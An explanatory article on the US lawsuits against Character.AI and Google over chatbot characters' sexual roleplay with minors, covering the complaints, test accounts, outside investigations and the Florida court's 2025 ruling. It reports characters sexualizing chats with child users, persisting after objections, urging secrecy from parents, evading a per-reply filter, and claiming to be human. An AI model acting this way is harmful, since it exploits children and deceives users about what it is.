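# Lawsuits against Character.AI alleging sexualized interactions with minors

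## What is Character.AI, and who sued it?

Character.AI is a chatbot app where people talk with AI characters, including figures from television and games, celebrity imitations, teachers, therapists and romantic partners. Character Technologies, Inc., a California start-up founded by two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, released it on the web in September 2022. In late 2024, three families sued the company, both founders and Google in federal court. Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued in October over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Two Texas families filed a joint suit in December over harm to a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. All three families accuse the company of, among other things, exposing their children to sexual conversations with its characters.

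Most of the public detail about these children comes from the two complaints, the documents that opened the lawsuits. In them, the plaintiffs' lawyers set out what they alleged and hoped to prove. Neither case reached a trial, so no judge or jury decided whether the allegations were true.

### How the app worked

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), the complaint filed for Garcia by the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, describes how the app worked. Users opened Character.AI on a phone or in a browser and picked one of the characters on display or created their own. To create one, they filled in a form with a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a short description, an opening greeting and a "definition", which was usually a sample of dialogue showing how the character should talk. They could keep the character private, share it by link or open it to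 everyone. Users could also write a "persona" for themselves, a name and description that the character would respond to.

After the greeting, all of the character's lines came from the company's large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language. The creator's form guided the model's responses, but they could depart from it. Creators could not read other people's conversations with their characters.

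This division of labour matters legally because Section 230, a US statute, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. Garcia's lawyers therefore pleaded that the harmful text was the company's own output, not a third party's.

The chat window looked like an ordinary messaging app. Three dots appeared before a reply, as if someone were typing, and the replies included hesitations such as "Uhm". Many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. One line in small type read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!", which Garcia's lawyers called deliberately hard to see. Within two weeks of her suit, the company reworded the line to tell users that they were talking to an AI chatbot and should treat its statements as fiction. The Texas families' complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), describes a test in which a character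 still claimed to be a real person when asked about the new wording.

The basic app was free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription added faster replies and some extra features. Garcia's lawyers estimated that the app had about 139,000 subscribers, which would bring in roughly $1.4 million a month against running costs they put at $30 million. They inferred that the company was valuable because it could use the conversations to train future models. That is plausible, but many start-ups lose money for years without any such plan.

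### Ages and age ratings

Users stated their own age when they signed up, and according to the Texas complaint, the company did nothing to check it. The younger Texas child, whom the court papers call B.R., was nine when she downloaded the app. Her lawyers presume she registered with an older age.

The other barrier was the age rating in the app stores. Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+ until the summer of 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. The sources differ slightly on the date. The Texas lawyers give July 2024 in most places and "July or August" in one, while the judge in the Florida case wrote that the lower rating applied "prior to August 2024". Garcia's lawyers relied partly on reviews in Apple's store, where children under 17 had complained that they could no longer use the app. Both complaints also describe the old rating as marketing to "children under 13", which is an exaggeration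 because the only children under 13 it covered were twelve-year-olds.

The parents of J.F., the older Texas child, had set Apple's parental controls to block anything rated above 12+. Character.AI's rating was low enough that he could install it at 15 without asking them. A 17+ rating would have blocked the installation on that device, but it would have done little to stop a child whose parents had set no such limit and who was willing to enter a false date of birth.

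### The founders and Google

De Freitas began building a chatbot at Google in 2017. Google introduced it in 2020 as Meena, but its leadership declined to release it to the public, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined the project. The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's LLMs. The chatbot became LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), and in 2021 the two men asked Google to release it. Google refused again.

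Some Google staff had worried that people would read meaning and intention into fluent text from a machine. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications," the research paper that accompanied the model, acknowledged a similar tendency for people to treat human-like systems as social partners even when they know that no human is there. Shazeer and De Freitas are among the paper's listed authors, and Garcia's lawyers cite it as evidence that the founders understood the risk before they started their company. The paper shows that they knew of the general tendency, but not whether they foresaw what it might do to a lonely fourteen-year-old.

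The two left Google in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023, Google's cloud division began supplying the specialised chips that ran the company's model. In exchange, it received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can later turn into shares. Around the same time, the company launched its phone app and raised $193 million from investors at a valuation of about $1 billion.

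On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google took a non-exclusive licence to the company's LLM and hired back both founders, along with several key employees. Google also gave up its convertible note. Character.AI stopped building models from scratch and began adapting open models made by others. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, dates the founders' departure to September 2024 and reports that Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI and that the remaining company sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026.

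Lawyers for the Texas families allege that Google and the founders agreed on a temporary separation so that the founders could develop the technology outside Google's safety rules and then hand it back. They make the claim "on information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet show it from direct knowledge. The sequence of events fits their account, but it fits equally well with two frustrated engineers leaving and their former employer later paying a great deal to get them back. In the Florida case, Google responded that it neither made nor distributed the app and had acted only as an investor and service provider.

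### Sewell Setzer and the Florida suit

Sewell Setzer turned 14 on 31 March 2023. His mother's lawyers believe he began using Character.AI on 14 April and say he downloaded it from Apple's store, although according to the court papers the phone app launched in May. He talked mostly with characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen, and the complaint describes many of these exchanges as romantic or sexual.

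By early summer he had become withdrawn, and he quit a school basketball team. Late in 2023 he started paying for the subscription with a cash card meant for school snacks. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and advised less time on social media.

On 23 February 2024, after he had trouble at school, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany". Five days later he found the phone and exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys character. He wrote about coming home to her, and the replies urged him to. He died by suicide that evening.

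Garcia filed suit on 22 October 2024 in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, on her own behalf and for her son's estate. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm, and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* calls the case the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. The defendants were Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia later offered to drop Alphabet from the suit.

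Garcia's complaint has eleven counts. The central ones allege strict product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Garcia alleged that the app was defectively designed and lacked warnings for children and parents. Parallel counts allege ordinary negligence. Another alleges negligence per se, which is negligence shown by the breach of a statute meant to protect people like the plaintiff; her lawyers cited Florida's law against the online sexual exploitation of children. The rest include wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, deceptive trade practices, and unjust enrichment from Sewell's subscription fees and personal data.

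To show that the app harmed Sewell, the complaint cites the timing of his decline, his therapist's view that some form of addiction was behind it, and his conversations on the app. Timing alone cannot separate the app's effect from whatever else was happening in his life. The therapist's view is weaker evidence than it seems, because the therapist was thinking of social media and had never heard of the app. The conversations are the most direct evidence, but the family had only some of them.

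Garcia asked for compensation and punitive damages. She also asked the court to order changes at the company, including warnings that the app was unsuitable for minors, filters on harmful content, limits on using children's data for training, and algorithmic disgorgement, which means deleting models built with data that a company had no right to use.

### The Texas suit

The same two organisations filed the second complaint against the same five defendants on 9 December 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. It covers two unrelated children in a single lawsuit. The complaint identifies both families only by initials to protect their privacy and safety, according to Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*.

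J.F., who is autistic, was 15 when he started using the app in about April 2023 and 17 when his mother, A.F., sued. According to the complaint, he stopped talking to his family almost entirely, lost twenty pounds within months, and became violent when his parents limited his screen time. His mother discovered the app on his phone in November 2023. The most serious allegations about him concern violence and self-harm more than sex. Her lawyers reproduce chatbot replies that discussed self-harm with him, disparaged his parents, and expressed understanding for children who kill their parents.

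B.R. was 11 when her mother, A.R., sued. An older child had shown her the app at a youth group, and she used it for almost two years before her mother found out in October 2024. The complaint's short section on B.R. alleges that the app repeatedly exposed her to sexual content unsuited to her age, but it quotes none of her conversations.

Most of the ten counts match Garcia's, but the consumer claim is under Texas law instead of Florida's, and there is no wrongful death claim. Two counts were not in Garcia's first complaint. One is under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13. B.R. was under 13 throughout. In the other, the plaintiffs accuse Google of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrongful act. Garcia's amended complaint,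 on which the Florida court ruled, also included an aiding and abetting count.

Like Garcia, the Texas families asked the court to order the deletion of models trained on improperly obtained data. They went further than she did by also asking it to take Character.AI offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects. The lawyers seem to have meant the shutdown to apply to adults too, for as long as the company had no reliable way to tell who was a minor.

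### What a motion to dismiss decides

In Florida, the defendants filed motions to dismiss. A defendant uses this kind of motion to ask the judge to end a case before the two sides exchange evidence, on the ground that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. The judge therefore assumes those facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, but does not have to accept the complaint's legal conclusions. A plaintiff has to plead enough facts to make the defendant's liability plausible, rather than just state that a product was "defective".

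Judge Anne Conway applied this standard on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The background section of her order opens with a notice that its facts come from Garcia's amended complaint and that the court takes them as true only for the purposes of the order. The section then states, without "allegedly", that Sewell "became addicted to the app" within a couple of months, so readers can easily mistake a claim by Garcia's lawyers for a judicial finding.

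## What sexual interactions with minors do the complaints describe?

Both complaints accuse Character.AI of drawing children into sexual roleplay, in which the child and a character take turns writing a scene. The evidence varies widely by child. Sewell's family had screenshots and at least one full transcript, J.F.'s parents had captured one sexual exchange, and B.R.'s lawyers quote no chats. To make up for part of the missing evidence, the lawyers used test accounts opened by adults posing as 13-year-olds.

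### Sewell's conversations

Sewell wrote to the *Game of Thrones* characters under invented names such as Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero. The complaint Garcia filed in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reproduces romantic or sexual exchanges with several of them, and one with a teacher character, Mrs. Barnes. In the milder examples, the characters describe kissing and touching him. Garcia's lawyers say the sexual roleplay with the Daenerys character lasted "weeks, possibly months". In his journal, Sewell listed sex and his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for.

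Judge Conway's May 2025 order, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, quotes some of these exchanges from the amended complaint, including Sewell's messages. In one, the Daenerys character asks him to stay faithful and to ignore the romantic or sexual interest of other women. Another begins as an affectionate greeting between the Rhaenyra character and a nephew. The character turned it romantic first, Sewell's reply went further, and the character answered in kind. Garcia's lawyers argue that his participation makes no difference, because a child cannot consent to sex and the app should not have played such a scene with a 14-year-old, whoever began it.

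They also say that Sewell had made his age clear, including in his chats, but they do not quote those messages alongside the claim. The Rhaenyra character called him "child", though that could have been part of the fiction.

Character.AI's main factual answer was that Sewell, not the character, had written the most sexually graphic responses. The app let users rewrite a character's reply and labeled the new version "edited". Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, made this claim and said an internal investigation had found that Sewell reworded some replies so that they became explicit, according to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*.

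Garcia's lawyers had already noted in their complaint that some of Sewell's surviving chats carry the "edited" label. They could not see the original replies, but thought these might have been either more harmful or less harmful, and that the company should have them. They believed screenshots without the label showed the character's replies as the app produced them.

The two accounts can both be true. Ruoti did not say how many replies were edited, and the claim covers only the "most sexually graphic" ones, so the app would still have written the others. But an edit probably affected later replies too, because an LLM continues from the text already in the conversation. Replies without the label may therefore have followed a direction that Sewell had set. Checking this would require the full logs.

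### J.F. and B.R.

*A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* documents one sexual exchange with J.F. The older-sister figure in a character named "Your mom and sister" made a sexual advance, and the character continued after J.F. objected ("Hey bro WTF you doing"). Other characters told him that they adored him or that he was cute, which is more romantic than sexual.

From this the lawyers conclude that the app targeted J.F. with extreme sexual themes, including incest. The exchange is good evidence that the app could continue despite a teenager's objection, but weak evidence of targeting. The character's name suggests that the family theme was there before J.F. opened the chat, and the lawyers do not say whether the app recommended the character or he found it by searching. Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025) reports that a Texas mother suing the company blamed "various" characters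 for engaging her autistic son with sexualized language. Her account fits J.F.'s case and implies that more than one character was involved, but it too is a parent's description rather than a chat log.

The claim about B.R. is broader and has less evidence to support it. Her lawyers say that the app exposed her "consistently to hypersexualized interactions" during almost two years of use, starting when she was nine, and that she developed sexualized behaviours prematurely as a result. They name no character, quote no chats and do not describe the behaviours, so outsiders have nothing to check. The lawyers may have wanted to protect an 11-year-old's privacy, or they may have had no chats to quote.

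She presumably gave an older age at sign-up, but the lawyers also say that both Texas children told characters that they were minors or otherwise made it clear. If she did both, her conversations contradicted the age on her account, and a filter that relied on that age would not have protected her.

Much of the chat record was inaccessible to the families. J.F.'s parents captured only a fraction of what they found on his phone, and his iPad stayed locked because he had changed the passcode and refused to open it. The families' lawyers say that chat histories are hard to download and do not always survive product upgrades, and that the defendants have "exclusive possession" of the remaining data. The published excerpts therefore include only what the parents happened to capture and the lawyers thought would help their case.

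The Texas lawyers state that the plaintiffs have not edited the screenshots in their complaint. They filed seven weeks after Garcia, so they were probably anticipating the defence that Character.AI had used about Sewell. Read strictly, the statement covers only the images, not anything J.F. might have rewritten in the app beforehand, although the "edited" label should have shown any such changes.

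Even where the complaints document the sexual content well, they don't show how much harm it did by itself. They also allege that characters kept bringing up suicide with Sewell and drew J.F. towards self-harm and violence. Garcia's lawyers list lost sleep and guilt over secret use among the things that damaged Sewell's mental health. J.F. had struggled at school before he used the app, though his lawyers say he then did well at home until about the summer of 2023. Neither complaint tries to separate the effect of sexual roleplay from everything else, and the lawyers may not have needed to, because they blamed the product as a whole.

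### The lawyers' test accounts

The tests are better documented than most of the children's chats because the testers could record everything. On 15 August 2024, a tester for Garcia's side opened an account with a birth date of 15 August 2011, so the supposed user turned 13 that day. The lawyers say the technology industry knows that such dates are often false. This is a fair criticism of weak age checks, but a false date could hide an adult as easily as a younger child.

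The tester spent just under an hour chatting with characters that the app recommended and recorded the screen. The lawyers attached the transcripts of the chats with two characters, "CEO" and "Step Sis", to the complaint as examples of sexual abuse. In the CEO chat, the tester at first wrote as a child might to a father, offering help and saying "I missed you, dad." The character turned the conversation into a sexual scene. The tester wrote 80 words in the whole chat, and the character wrote 4,135.

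That imbalance makes it hard to argue that the tester dictated the scene, but it does not quite prove that the character led throughout, since a short message can prompt a long reply. Garcia's lawyers acknowledge that in their tests the characters sometimes started the sexual content and sometimes joined in after the tester flirted.

During the August test, a pop-up from the app's filter appeared eight times to report that the character had generated inappropriate content, but the sexual content continued. The filter seems to have checked each reply separately. It could withhold an inappropriate reply, but it did not end the chat or steer the character away from the subject, even though the account listed the user's age as 13.

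Other characters responded better. "Ella - Dating Coach" advised the supposed 13-year-old not to rush into anything. "Eddie Explains" said the user was a bit young for explicit detail, then gave some until the filter stopped it. The first response reads like fairly ordinary advice, though the lawyers present both as failures.

All of this comes from the plaintiffs. The testing for Garcia's complaint took about two hours, and her lawyers chose which transcripts to attach. They claim that most of the characters the app displayed were designed for sexual engagement, but they give no count. The Texas lawyers ran new tests on other subjects, such as legal advice and violence, but for sexual content with a supposed child they relied mainly on the August recording used in Garcia's complaint.

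The August test may understate how graphic the app was when Sewell and J.F. used it in 2023. The lawyers believe that Character.AI tightened its content settings in July 2024, and they cite app-store reviewers who complained that the app had been far more graphic before.

### Tests by outside groups

A much larger test a year later found the same kind of behaviour. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers working with Heat Initiative, another online child-safety group, posed as five children aged 12 to 15. Each persona had its own account, registered to a minor. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the youngest the app allowed, but the researcher playing her told each character that she was 12.

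The researchers picked ten characters for each persona, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked with each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and stated the child's age in the first five. They dropped characters that gave only perfunctory answers and talked with the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes each. In about 50 hours of conversation, they counted 669 harmful replies and classified 296 of them, or about six an hour, as grooming or sexual exploitation.

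All the grooming conversations involved characters with adult personas. The researchers recorded characters that flirted, took part in simulated sexual acts, and told the supposed child to hide the relationship from parents. The filter again blocked some messages. After one was blocked, the character urged the 12-year-old persona to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private.

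These numbers do not measure what an average child on the app would see. The researchers chose characters for their appeal to each persona and spent most of their time with the most responsive ones. They also raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations, and in several published examples the supposed child encourages the romance. A single scene could add many replies to the count. But ParentsTogether Action published full transcripts, so readers can judge who led each conversation. A child who is curious about romance is also a realistic user, so it is not obviously unfair for a tester to play along.

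A smaller investigation found similar behaviour. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, tried a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The character had logged more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting after the adult reporter claimed to be a child, according to Fortune (2025). Character.AI later removed it. This evidence comes from a single character, whose subject was an obvious warning sign.

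Both investigations took place well after the children in the lawsuits had stopped using the app, and Character.AI had changed its models and safety features by then, so the findings cannot show what Sewell or B.R. saw. But they make it less likely that the lawyers' August 2024 result was a fluke or a product of their method.

### Who writes a character's replies?

Users had created many of the characters, so the company's obvious defence was that the person who invented "Step Sis" was responsible for what it wrote. Both sets of plaintiffs' lawyers tried to rebut that defence in advance.

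A character's creator may write its opening greeting. The app shows the creator's username beside that line because, the company explains, "the system did not generate this text". The creator has no part in the later conversation, and the plaintiffs' lawyers take the company's explanation as an admission that the system generates everything after the greeting.

The lawyers also discuss the creator's "definition" of the character, which shifts the probabilities an LLM uses to produce text but cannot guarantee that the model will follow it. They add that patterns from the training data influence the output more than a creator's instructions do, so a model trained on a lot of sexual text may drift towards sexual content even when the creator has forbidden it.

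In June 2024, a tester working for Garcia's side opened an account as a 13-year-old and created a character based on Beth Dutton, from the television series *Yellowstone*. The tester wrote in the character's instructions that Beth "would never kiss or be sexual with anyone", but the character kissed the tester within a few exchanges.

The same tester made two more characters. "Maggie Lawson" was instructed never to tell stories but told one as soon as the tester asked. "Clean Talker" was instructed never to curse but listed curse words on request. When the tester opened a new chat and asked again, Clean Talker hesitated before giving some.

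The lawyers conclude that a well-meaning creator could set up a harmless character and the company's model could still make the character behave sexually toward a child. On that view, the sexual content is the company's own because the company trained the model and decided what it could output.

The Beth Dutton test is strong evidence that the model produced the kiss even though the creator had tried to prevent it. But it does not show that creators have no influence. Clean Talker's hesitation in the second chat suggests that the instructions had some effect. The Texas complaint also includes a counterexample, in which a character behaved roughly as its public profile described. The profile mentioned "pedophilic and abusive tendencies", and the character pursued a user presented as a 15-year-old girl, according to a November 2024 *Futurism* article.

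Judge Conway's order put the point more moderately than the lawyers had. She wrote that what users enter influences custom characters, but that the characters "rely primarily" on the app's programming and training data. She took this from Garcia's allegations and was not making a finding, though it seems about right as a description of how LLMs work. The person chatting also has influence, as Sewell's edits show, so the model, the creator and the child may all contribute to a sexual reply, although only the company controlled the model and the filter.

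### The alleged causes

The lawyers offer several explanations for the app's behavior, most of them inferred from its output. They first say that the company trained its model on data known to contain sexually explicit material, and possibly child sexual abuse material. The articles they cite are about other collections, including a set of books and a dataset for image generators, and as the complaints describe them, none establishes what Character.AI used. A model trained on large amounts of internet text very plausibly absorbed sexual writing. The claim about abuse material is much more serious, and the complaints offer no evidence for it that is specific to Character.AI.

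They also allege that the company tuned the model to keep users talking. Training that rewards replies people like can make a model too agreeable, a tendency known as sycophancy, and such a model will tend to go along with flirtation or escalate it. The lawyers add that sexual attention is especially compelling to insecure and inexperienced adolescents, and that the company trained the model on the resulting conversations. Sycophancy could explain a character that joins in, but it fits less well with the character "Your mom and sister", which continued after J.F. had objected. The complaints cite no internal document showing that the company wanted sexual content to increase engagement, though the defendants would have held any such document.

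The best-supported allegation is that the app treated minors the same as adults. Ruoti largely confirmed this to CBS News in October 2024, saying that "the user experience is the same for any age" and that stricter features for minors were coming. Ruoti also said that the existing protections against sexual content applied to everyone and took account of minors' particular sensitivities. In the August recording, those protections did little on an account with a stated age of 13.

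After the Texas suit, a company spokesperson described a separate model for teenagers that "reduces the likelihood of encountering sensitive or suggestive content", according to Michigan Public (2024). The company did not offer teenagers this model when Sewell and J.F. were using the app.

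## Why did the judge let the Florida case proceed against Character.AI and Google?

Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's case proceed because, taking the facts as Garcia alleged them, the defendants had not shown that the law ruled it out. They mainly argued that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, barred every claim, and that Character.AI was not a "product" under product liability law. Conway, who sits in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, heard oral argument on 28 April 2025 and rejected both arguments for the time being in a 49-page order filed on 21 May. She dismissed one claim. Some of the others survived on fairly thin reasoning, including the one most directly about sexual messages to a child.

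### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies argued that Garcia was really suing over words. In its motion, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company likened her case to earlier failed suits over music, films, television and video games. It said the changes she wanted would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech, so it was relying on its users' rights as listeners, not on any right of its own to speak.

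Litigants usually cannot rely on other people's rights, but courts often make an exception for sellers. Conway cited *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that barred the sale of weak beer to men under 21 and to women under 18. The Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge the law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights because she saw the company in a similar position, since Garcia wanted to restrict what it could distribute to them.

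Character.AI still had to show that what its users received was speech. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the app's characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, and chatting with them to talking with people on social media. The Supreme Court has given First Amendment protection to video games and to some of what social media companies do, but Conway said the question was how chatbots resemble those media, and the defendants had not developed their comparisons enough to answer it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world, and Conway wanted a reason of that kind for chatbots.

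Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires an intention to express something. Conway agreed with the defendants that this test was designed for conduct, such as burning a flag, and not for words. But courts use it to decide whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, so she inferred that speech must itself be expressive.

To decide whether a chatbot's output was expressive, Conway turned to an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts taking a particular position carries out its owner's expressive choice. But she wondered whether the same holds when the owner tells an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", since an LLM would then decide what counts as hateful and perhaps no human would have made the choice. Conway thought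 Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

Conway declined to end the case on a defence that she found insufficiently argued and on which there was no binding precedent. She did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the defence again once there was evidence about how the model worked.

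### Critics of the speech ruling

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech non-profit, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that arranging words into intelligible messages is about as clear an example of speech as there is. It said the rights belonged not to the chatbot but to the developers, who choose the training material and tune the model, and to the users, whose messages steer the replies. FIRE also argued that a hired actor playing a *Game of Thrones* character would plainly be engaged in protected expression.

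FIRE and the law scholar Clay Calvert both objected to Conway's use of Barrett's opinion. Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and said only that the answer "might" be different for AI. In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert also argued that it was odd to decide a question about listeners by asking about an editor's choices. Barrett was asking whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software removes other people's posts, but Conway had already held that the rights at stake in Garcia's case were users' rights to receive speech.

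Calvert's objection seems to me the best of these, but it is incomplete. Listeners have a right to receive speech, so someone still has to decide whether text that no person composed is speech. *Brown* helps the company less than Calvert suggests, because people generally wrote the dialogue in the games of that period. FIRE tried to address this problem by arguing that developers train a model to produce the outputs they intend. It cited *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which a federal judge in Illinois held in April 2025 that the First Amendment covered a game's algorithms because they generated what their human creators intended. An LLM fits that description less well. In the test that Garcia's side ran with the Beth Dutton character, the model did what its creator had told it not to do, and Character Technologies presumably did not intend it to write sexual scenes for 13-year-olds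 either.

The dispute over whether the chatbot's replies were speech put both sides in an awkward position. The more closely a company ties its chatbot's replies to its own expressive choices, the easier it becomes to hold the company responsible for them. Garcia's lawyers, as FIRE noticed, called the replies the defendants' own "words" in the amended complaint, but then argued that they were not speech.

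FIRE's lawyers also asked whether, if AI output is not speech, the government could forbid AI systems to criticise officials or make them leave the Tuskegee Airmen out of a student's history project. These are serious worries about a rule that no LLM output is ever speech. Conway did not adopt such a rule, but her reasoning gives little sign of which output she would have considered speech.

Even if chatbot output is speech, the Constitution may not protect it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, said that speech does not automatically receive constitutional protection and noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Matthew Bergman, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said in the same article that it was "repugnant" to suppose a minor had a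 constitutional right to be groomed by a machine. Character Technologies had tried to preempt this kind of argument in its motion by arguing that the output fell into no unprotected category, such as incitement or obscenity, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role-Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*. Conway did not reach that question, though for sexual roleplay with a 14-year-old it would probably have mattered more than whether an LLM's output is speech.

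### Is the app a product?

Florida's strict liability rules apply only to products, and the standard examples are physical things such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products. Parents who blamed violent games or *Dungeons & Dragons* for a death have lost for this reason.

Conway separated Garcia's allegations about content, including the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from those about the app's design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The sexual conversations could still be relevant as the harm that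 a design defect had allowed.

Conway's closest Florida authority was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A state trial court called the app a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not the ideas in it. Conway also cited a case against the dating app Grindr. Its facts were somewhat closer to Garcia's because it was about weak age checks, but the opinion she cited was only a recommendation to a judge, who never adopted it because the parties ended the case first.

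The distinction between design and content is easier to apply to a distracting taxi app than to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design matter, but the human mannerisms are harder to classify because some of them, such as "Uhm", are words in a character's replies. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but a plaintiff could say something similar about almost any harmful content that a better filter would have stopped. A trial would have had to test whether a jury could separate design from content.

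### The remaining claims

The claim closest to the sexual allegations was negligence per se. Garcia relied on a Florida statute that makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live over the internet if the person knows, or should know, that a viewer is under 16. The defendants replied that she had not alleged any simulated sexual activity. Conway quoted two messages, one in which the Daenerys character asked Sewell to ignore other women's interest and one in which the Rhaenyra character kissed him passionately. She said both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" on whether such exchanges simulate sexual activity, and she let the claim stand.

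That is a weak win for Garcia, because Conway did not find that written roleplay falls under the statute and did not discuss whose intention would count when a model generates the text. The first message she quoted describes no sexual act. The Texas families brought a matching claim, but no ruling on it is known.

For the ordinary negligence claim, Conway had to decide whether the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. In Florida, people generally have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but Conway rejected this because they cited no authority for it. She still found a duty, because Florida law also imposes one on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control, and Garcia had alleged at length that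 the defendants knew of the app's dangers.

The defendants also attacked the failure-to-warn claim, saying that Garcia had not shown that she restricted her son's technology or habitually read warnings. Conway knew of no rule requiring a plaintiff to plead that. Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the risks was enough. The deceptive trade practices claim survived because Garcia had alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. Conway noted, however, that Garcia had never alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed.

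Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, without allowing Garcia to plead it again. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and an appeals court applying Florida law had held that sexually explicit comments and invitations were not outrageous enough. Even if the conduct had qualified, it was aimed at Sewell, not his mother, who was not present.

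### Google's liability

Google said it had not made the app and was only an investor and service provider. Garcia offered two theories for holding it liable anyway, and Conway found both plausible on the facts alleged.

The first theory treats Google as a component part manufacturer, a firm that supplies part of a finished product. Such a firm is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it had a substantial role in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. Google said the complaint identified no proprietary Google part in the app. Conway agreed that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's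 specialised chips. Conway considered this enough to suggest a substantial role. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its replies.

The second theory, aiding and abetting, requires that a defendant substantially helped and actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Conway found it plausible to infer that Google knew, because its staff had studied the dangers to users posed by LaMDA, the model on which Garcia says Character.AI was built.

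This seems to me the weakest step in the order. Conway compared the research with a case in which investigators at the bank Wells Fargo had noticed unusual activity in a fraudster's accounts. Those investigators were examining the wrongdoer's own conduct, whereas Google's staff had studied an earlier Google model. What they learned about that model does not show that Google knew what Character Technologies later released to children. Google might have learned this through its close relationship with the start-up, but Garcia did not yet have evidence that it did.

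Google's side relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) to dispute that it had given substantial help. In that case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided the terrorist group ISIS merely because it used their platforms as anyone else could. Conway distinguished Google's cloud services because, according to Garcia, they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the industry group Chamber of Progress objected that *Taamneh* requires culpable, intentional participation, and that Conway's reading creates uncertainty for every company that supplies internet infrastructure. They have a point, since cloud companies routinely adapt services to large customers, but Conway also relied on the amount and duration of the help and the close ties between the companies.

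Google partly succeeded in challenging the unjust enrichment claim. Conway held that Google could not owe Garcia anything merely because it later received models trained on users' data. She let the claim proceed on the narrower allegation that Google had gained access to the data itself, including Sewell's, though she said this allegation might turn out to be untrue.

Garcia had offered at the April hearing to drop Alphabet from the case. Conway dismissed the claims against it without prejudice, so Garcia could have brought them again.

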